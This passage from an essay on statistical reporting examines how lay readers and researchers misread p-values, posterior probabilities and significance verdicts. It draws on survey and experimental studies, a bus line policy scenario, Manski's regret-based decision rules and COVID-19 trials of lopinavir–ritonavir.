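Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Why are There not More Bayesian Clinical Trials?*, studied understanding more directly by describing a pilot study to medical researchers and asking them to interpret a p-value, a posterior probability, a confidence interval and a credible interval from it. They also asked about the researchers' experience with Bayesian methods, what kept them from using them, and how they would prefer to learn about them. A blog post of the same title by Cytel, a company that provides software and services for clinical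 trials, quotes one of the survey's conclusions, that clinicians who receive accurate interpretations of both kinds of result generally find the Bayesian results more useful.

This preference supports the argument that a posterior probability is closer to what clinicians want to know. It does not show that they would interpret one correctly without help, because it came after someone had explained what the results meant. The survey team also concluded that clinical researchers lack knowledge of Bayesian methods and have too few teaching materials designed for them. A patient or newspaper reader who sees "a 96% probability of benefit" usually gets no explanation, and may find the figure useful because they have mistaken it for their own chance of getting better.

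Statisticians who work on trials are not confident that posterior probabilities would solve the problem. *Interpretation of statistical findings in randomised trials* (Hemming, Kudrna and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 101 of them in the UK, Australia and Canada about ways to prevent misinterpretation.

| Proposed remedy | Would help | Might help | Would not help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting confidence intervals | 72% | 22% | 6% |
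| More education | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| Reporting posterior probabilities | 21% | 42% | 36% |
| Not reporting p-values | 20% | 38% | 42% |

These are opinions, and the experiments give reasons to doubt the two most popular ones. Among Lai's and Hoekstra's participants, cliffs were at least as common or as large with intervals as with p-values, and the editors who denied that 8.2 months was longer than 7.5 were well educated. The survey did not specify who needed more education or what they should learn. Courses that taught people to estimate the size of an effect might help, while more practice at comparing p-values with 0.05 could make matters worse. One of Hemming and colleagues' respondents blamed statisticians, who "have taught and promoted misleading ideas in the past".

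### From researchers to lay readers

Unlike researchers, most lay readers have never heard of the 0.05 threshold, so they can react to it only if the report explains it or uses the words "not significant".

The Irish respondents seemed to react to the threshold, while McShane and Gal's untrained students did not. Suzuki's explanation is that people can learn the rule in a statistics course or from the previous paragraph of a survey, and may then treat results on either side of the threshold as different in kind.

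If this is right, dropping the verdict should help lay readers more than it helps researchers, who often look for significance even when a report never mentions it. But lay readers might then ignore the p-value and treat the noisy bus line estimate as no less reliable than the precise one.

The percentages from these studies should not be applied to the public. All seven earlier cliff studies that Muradchanian and colleagues list tested researchers, students or graduates, mostly in psychology, and their own participants had to know what a Bayes factor was. Chandler's experiments came closer to testing lay readers for a cliff, since they varied the strength of the evidence and asked participants how certain they were of their decisions. But the available results do not show how participants' answers changed just above and below p = 0.05.

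Muradchanian's results suggest that people respond more gradually to a number when they have not learned a cut-off for it. Lay readers currently have no cut-off for posterior probabilities, but they could learn one. If news reports began to say that a drug with a 96% probability of benefit had missed the FDA's 97.5% requirement, some readers might conclude that the drug does not work.

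## What a refusal to act shows, and which choice was right

The cliff studies asked people how confident they were in an effect. The Irish and American policy experiments mainly asked what people would do, which depends on their goals and risk tolerance as well as their beliefs.

### Four reasons for saying no

A respondent who rejected the bus line after reading "not statistically significant" might have believed it would have no effect, which is the misreading Suzuki infers. But they might have found the evidence too uncertain, disliked the risk of worse traffic, or deferred to the 5% rule. All four reasons lead to the same answer to a yes-or-no question.

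Economists face this problem when they infer people's beliefs from their choices. Charles Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half. They may do so because they care about fairness, as experimenters have inferred, or because they are selfish and expect the other player to reject low offers. Manski considers six types of proposer, combining two sets of preferences with three sets of beliefs, and four of the six make the same even offer.

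Deciding against a policy also doesn't require a conclusion about whether it works. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), Manski criticizes philosophers and statisticians for assuming that people must accept one hypothesis and reject the others before they can act. A city could introduce the bus line as a reasonable gamble, or turn it down, without concluding whether it works.

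### Questions that would tell the reasons apart

Three further questions would have helped. The table gives the answers we might expect from people with each reason for saying no.

| Reason for saying no | How likely is a reduction? | How large would it be? | Would you pay for another trial? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No effect | Very unlikely | Zero | No |
| Too uncertain | A wide range, such as 30% to 90% | A wide range | Yes |
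| Aversion to risk | Likely | Several per cent | Yes, if it could rule out worse traffic |
| The 5% rule | Any answer | Any answer | Yes, if the result could become significant |

The second row requires a survey that accepts ranges. Manski suggests letting people state a range of probabilities when their beliefs are too vague for a single number. A researcher could identify people who were following the rule by repeating the question without it. The question about size would also identify readers who take "not significant" to mean "small", as many of Kühberger's students seemed to.

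Asking for a probability works better in the significance groups than in the Bayesian ones, because people who have just read "68%" may repeat it without understanding it, while people who have read only a p-value and a verdict have to form their own estimate. It would be strong evidence of the misreading if most of those who rejected the bus line put the chance of a reduction near zero, and strong evidence against it if most said 60% or 70%.

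### Experiments that measured beliefs

In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) asked people for both a judgement and a decision about the same evidence. They analysed answers from 622 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, who played a fantasy sports game for real bonuses. Without a new player, each participant's team had a 50% chance of winning an award worth $3.17 million in game money. A new player cost $1 million, so paying made sense only if it raised the chance of winning above about 82%. Participants looked at charts of the team's predicted scores with and without the player, estimated how often the team would score more with the player, and then decided whether to pay.

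People underestimated the player's effect with every type of chart. The average error was 8.6 percentage points with dot plots, in which each of 20 dots stood for a 5% chance, and 14.8 points with 95% intervals. But the charts that led to the best estimates did not always lead to the best decisions. When the predicted scores varied widely, people paid for new players too readily. This bias was smallest when they saw intervals or smooth curves without a marked average.

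In Kale and colleagues' game, many people who badly underestimated the effect still made nearly optimal decisions. Kale and colleagues suggest that people use different shortcuts for estimating and deciding. Similarly, McShane and Gal found that many journal editors who would not say that Drug A was better still preferred to take it. Kale's game fixed the costs and rewards, which Suzuki's scenario left to each respondent, but a person's decisions were still a poor guide to their estimates. However, nobody in the game was told whether a result was statistically significant.

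In 2020 Yea-Seul Kim and colleagues reported a larger, preregistered experiment with 4,800 people in *Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data*. They used Bayes' theorem to calculate what each person should believe given their prior and the new data, then measured how far the person's updated belief was from that.

Kim's team compared an ordinary display of the uncertainty in the data with two displays meant to help people update their beliefs. One showed people the posterior distribution that followed from their own prior, and the other showed the uncertainty in the data relative to their own uncertainty. With a sample of 158, both brought people's beliefs closer to the standard on average. With a sample of 5,208, people strayed further from the standard, and how much the displays helped seemed to depend on how inclined people were to trust the source. The standard takes the data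 at face value, so someone who doubts the source may have good reason to change their beliefs less than it prescribes.

Under this benchmark, which the policy experiments lack, two people with different priors can reach different conclusions and both be right. For example, someone with the sceptical prior for the bus line (standard deviation 7) starts with a 50% probability of a reduction and should move to 79% after seeing the noisy estimate. If they stayed at 50%, they would have ignored the evidence, and if they dropped to near zero, they would probably have read "not significant" as "no effect".

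But Kim's study did not compare a posterior distribution with a significance verdict. The ordinary display already showed the uncertainty in the data. Participants also did not choose a policy. The posterior display gave participants the answer the researchers were looking for, so some of the improvement could have come from copying it. The results support showing people how new data should change their beliefs, but do not reveal what people believe after reading "not significant".

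### Who should have chosen the bus line

To judge which choice was right, we need to express the bus line's cost in the same units as its benefit. A person's break-even point is the smallest reduction in traffic jams that would make the bus line worth its cost to them. Someone who cares only about the expected reduction should say yes if that reduction is above their break-even point.

With a flat prior, the expected reduction is 8% for both the precise and the noisy estimate, so a person who cares only about the expected reduction should make the same choice in both cases. The noisy estimate makes a bad result more likely, but also a very good one, and the two balance out.

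With the sceptical prior, the expected reduction is 6.4% for the precise estimate and 4% for the noisy one. Anyone with a break-even point between 4% and 6.4% should support the line after the precise estimate and reject it after the noisy one. Support can therefore reasonably be somewhat lower after the noisy estimate, even if nobody misreads anything.

Risk aversion can make the fall larger. Suppose someone counts each point of worse traffic three times as heavily as a point of improvement. With the sceptical prior and the noisy estimate, possible improvements add 4.6 points to the expected reduction and possible worsening subtracts 0.6, which leaves 4. Tripling the 0.6 lowers the value to about 2.8 points.

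The table shows the value of the bus line to four kinds of people, in percentage points of traffic reduction. It also shows how many would support the line if their break-even points ranged evenly from 0 to 7.

| Prior and attitude to risk | Value, precise estimate | Value, noisy estimate | Support, precise | Support, noisy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat, expected reduction only | 8.0 | 8.0 | 100% | 100% |
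| Flat, worse traffic counts triple | 8.0 | 7.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Sceptical, expected reduction only | 6.4 | 4.0 | 91% | 57% |
| Sceptical, worse traffic counts triple | 6.4 | 2.8 | 91% | 40% |

In the last row, support falls by about 50 points among people who understand the evidence perfectly, more than the 43-point fall in Suzuki's significance groups. In the first two rows, support does not fall at all, which is closer to the 7-point fall in the Bayesian groups. So either a 43-point or a 7-point fall could be reasonable in some population.

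The gap between the two falls shows that the framing affected people's decisions, but not which framing led them further from the decision they would have made if they had fully understood the evidence.

Sceptical readers could have had a good reason to react differently to the two framings. A p-value leaves readers to apply their own prior, whereas a posterior probability already includes one. Someone who doubts that bus lines do much for traffic might take that doubt into account when reading the p-value but accept "correct with a probability of 68%" as the final answer. The Bayesian groups would then have been too trusting, since the 68% came from a flat prior that the scenario did not mention.

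Still, yes was probably the better answer for most of the Irish respondents. The line was cheap, so many people's break-even points were probably low. Someone who needed a 2% reduction to break even should say yes in every row of the table. Justifying a no would take a more sceptical prior. If the prior's standard deviation were 3.5 instead of 7, for example, the noisy estimate would imply an expected reduction of only 1.6%.

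A "no" can also be a decision to wait. Someone with the sceptical prior who cares only about the expected reduction and has a break-even point of 5% should say no after the noisy estimate, but there is still a 42% chance that the true reduction is above 5%. A new trial with four times as much data might change their decision, so it would be worth up to 1.2 points of traffic reduction to them, but it would be worth nothing to someone certain that the line has no effect.

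### The advantage of the existing policy

Significance rules favour whatever is already in place. Chandler and colleagues argue that scientists can wait for evidence to accumulate, while practitioners have to choose the best option based on what they know now. A school district that keeps its old software because the new product's results are "not significant" has still made a choice, and its students may do worse as a result.

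Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, makes a similar complaint about medicine. Researchers usually allow a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better than the old one, but a 10% to 20% chance of missing one that is better. Statistical theory doesn't justify this difference, and the test doesn't account for how much patients lose from each error. Manski would judge a decision rule by its regret, the probability of a wrong choice multiplied by the loss it causes.

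*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives an example of how much this can matter. Patients with a terminal cancer live one year on average with the existing treatment. With a new treatment, they would live either four months or five years on average, and nobody knows which. The table compares a conventional test with one that reverses the two error rates.

| | Average loss if the new treatment is worse | Average loss if the new treatment is better |
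| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% chance of wrongly adopting it, 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it | 12 days | 9.6 months |
| 20% chance of wrongly adopting it, 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it | 49 days | 73 days |

The conventional test protects patients well against the small loss and badly against the large one.

A simple alternative is to choose whichever treatment had the better average result in the trial. Manski reports that in common settings this comes close to minimizing the largest possible regret, without a prior. For the bus line, the equivalent rule is to say yes if the 8% estimate is above the break-even point. The flat prior gives the same advice, which does not depend on how precise the estimate is.

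People who care more about harm than benefit may want a stricter rule, but ordinary caution does not justify the usual threshold. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, reports that a one-sided test at the 5% level makes sense for someone who weighs losses from adopting a bad policy 102 times as heavily as losses from missing a good one. Weighing them three times as heavily would justify a 34% level. The noisy bus line estimate, with a one-sided p-value of 12.5%, easily meets that level.

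Manski also describes a trial from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers in China gave 99 severely ill patients the antiviral combination lopinavir–ritonavir on top of standard care, and 100 others standard care alone. Within 28 days, 19 patients on the antivirals and 25 on standard care alone had died. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in death rates ran from 17.3 percentage points lower with the antivirals to 5.7 points higher, and the researchers concluded that "no benefit was observed". Manski objects that the result was suggestive evidence of a benefit, and that there was little reason to defer to standard care for a new disease that doctors did not yet know how to treat well.

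With a flat prior, the trial gives an 84% probability that the drugs reduced deaths. A much larger trial, reported by Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020) in *Lopinavir–ritonavir in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, did not find a reduction. It was part of a trial programme running at 176 UK hospitals. The systematic review *Antiviral Therapeutic Approaches for SARS-CoV-2 Infection* reports that, among 5,040 patients, the risk of death was 1.03 times as high with the drugs as without them, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.17.

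So a doctor who acted on the 84% would probably have given patients a treatment that did little or nothing to prevent death. The 84% may still have been right, because about one in six treatments with that probability should fail to help. The earlier conclusion was still unjustified, since 199 patients were too few to rule out a large benefit. But the outcome shows why the prior matters. If we assume before the trial that the drugs have a two-in-three chance of changing mortality by less than 3 percentage points, the expected reduction drops from 5.8 points to 1.2, and the probability of any reduction drops to 67%.

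### Costly changes on weak evidence

Strict rules have another advantage when the people proposing a policy would profit from it. Tetenov imagines a company that knows whether its product works and a regulator that does not. The company has to pay for a trial before it can apply for approval. If the trial costs €1 million and approval is worth €20 million, a 5% chance of approval is worth €1 million, so a company with a useless product can expect no profit from testing it against a 5% threshold.

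If the regulator instead approved anything with at least an 80% flat-prior probability of benefit, one useless product in five would pass. The company's expected profit from running a trial would rise to €3 million, and the regulator could expect many more useless products. This incentive is a better defence of strict thresholds than ordinary caution, especially for products like educational software, which companies sell to schools. But the right threshold depends on the cost of a trial and the value of approval, so it will not always be 5%. The argument is also less relevant to the Irish scenario, which did not mention anyone who would profit from the bus line.

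Seeing a probability of benefit can also lead people to pay too much for a small expected gain. Chandler and colleagues report that the Bayesian framing increased support for new software even when the probability of an improvement was only 52.9%. With a flat prior and the standard error of about 15 points from their first experiment, that probability corresponds to an expected gain of about one point on the year-end test. A district would be unwise to retrain its teachers for such a small gain unless retraining cost almost nothing.

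The researcher who described the first experiment for Brookings favoured switching to the new product but wrote that "it would not be the right choice for everyone", because the choice depends on transition costs and local preferences. Suppose a district's transition costs are equivalent to 3 points. It should switch if it expects the 10-point gain implied by a flat prior, but keep its current product if disappointing results elsewhere have lowered the expected gain to 1 point.
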